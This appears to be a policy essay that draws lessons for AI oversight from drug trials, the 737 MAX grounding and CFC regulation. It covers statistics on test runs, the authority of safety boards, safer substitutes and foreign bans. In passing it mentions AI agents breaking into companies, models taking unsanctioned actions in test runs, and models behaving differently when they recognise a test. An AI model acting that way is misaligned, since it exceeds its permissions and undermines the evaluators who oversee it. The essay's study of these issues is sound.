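AI developers can count some harms easily. When an agent breaks into another company, records of what it did can link the attack to a particular model. The FDA had more trouble counting the harms from Vioxx because heart attacks are common and doctors can't tell which ones a drug caused. Harm from customers' misuse of AI is also hard to count, since criminals commit fraud and cyberattacks without AI too. The catastrophe that many researchers fear most has not happened, so developers can't estimate its likelihood by counting past cases.

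Testing an AI model is much faster than testing a drug. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in 2026. If a later model took such actions in 5 of 122 runs, Z would be about 1.3, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many runs and the same proportions, Z would be about 4.2. Evaluators could collect that evidence in days or weeks, whereas APPROVe took years. But test runs resemble each other more than patients do, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so a result from many runs can look more certain than it is.

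Unlike most outside evaluators of AI, a clinical trial's safety board sees the results as they come in, and everyone expects the company to respond to its advice. APPROVe's board could only recommend ending the trial, but ignoring it would have exposed Merck to lawsuits and to a revolt by the doctors running the trial. The evaluators that OpenAI hired in November 2026 have similar access but less authority. OpenAI could give them more by agreeing in advance which findings would lead to a pause and promising to publish its reasons if it overruled them. Medical journals expect similar openness. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks researchers to explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines.

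Substitutes exist for some risky practices but not others. Customers can return to an older model, much as airlines could fly older planes while the 737 MAX was grounded. A developer that wants the world's most capable model has no safer product to use instead. Safer ways to train that model may be like the early substitutes for CFCs, which worked but were too expensive while competitors could still use CFCs. A law requiring every developer to use the safer method would remove that disadvantage.

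Such a law would probably suit some developers better than others, and critics already suspect that Anthropic supports regulation for this reason. DuPont's history suggests that a rule can be good even when a company supports it out of self-interest. DuPont expected to profit from the Montreal Protocol, and the protocol still protected the ozone layer. But legislators should check a company's proposals against independent evidence, especially proposals about substitutes it wants to sell. In 1990 DuPont urged Congress not to restrict substitutes that still damaged ozone, and Congress limited them anyway.

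Aviation regulators can ground a plane because it needs their approval to fly. They can do so before the manufacturer's home government acts, as China did when it grounded the MAX before the United States. Foreign regulators could similarly restrict an AI model in their own markets. If they coordinated a ban, the developer would lose many customers, but the ban would not apply to training or internal use in an American data centre.
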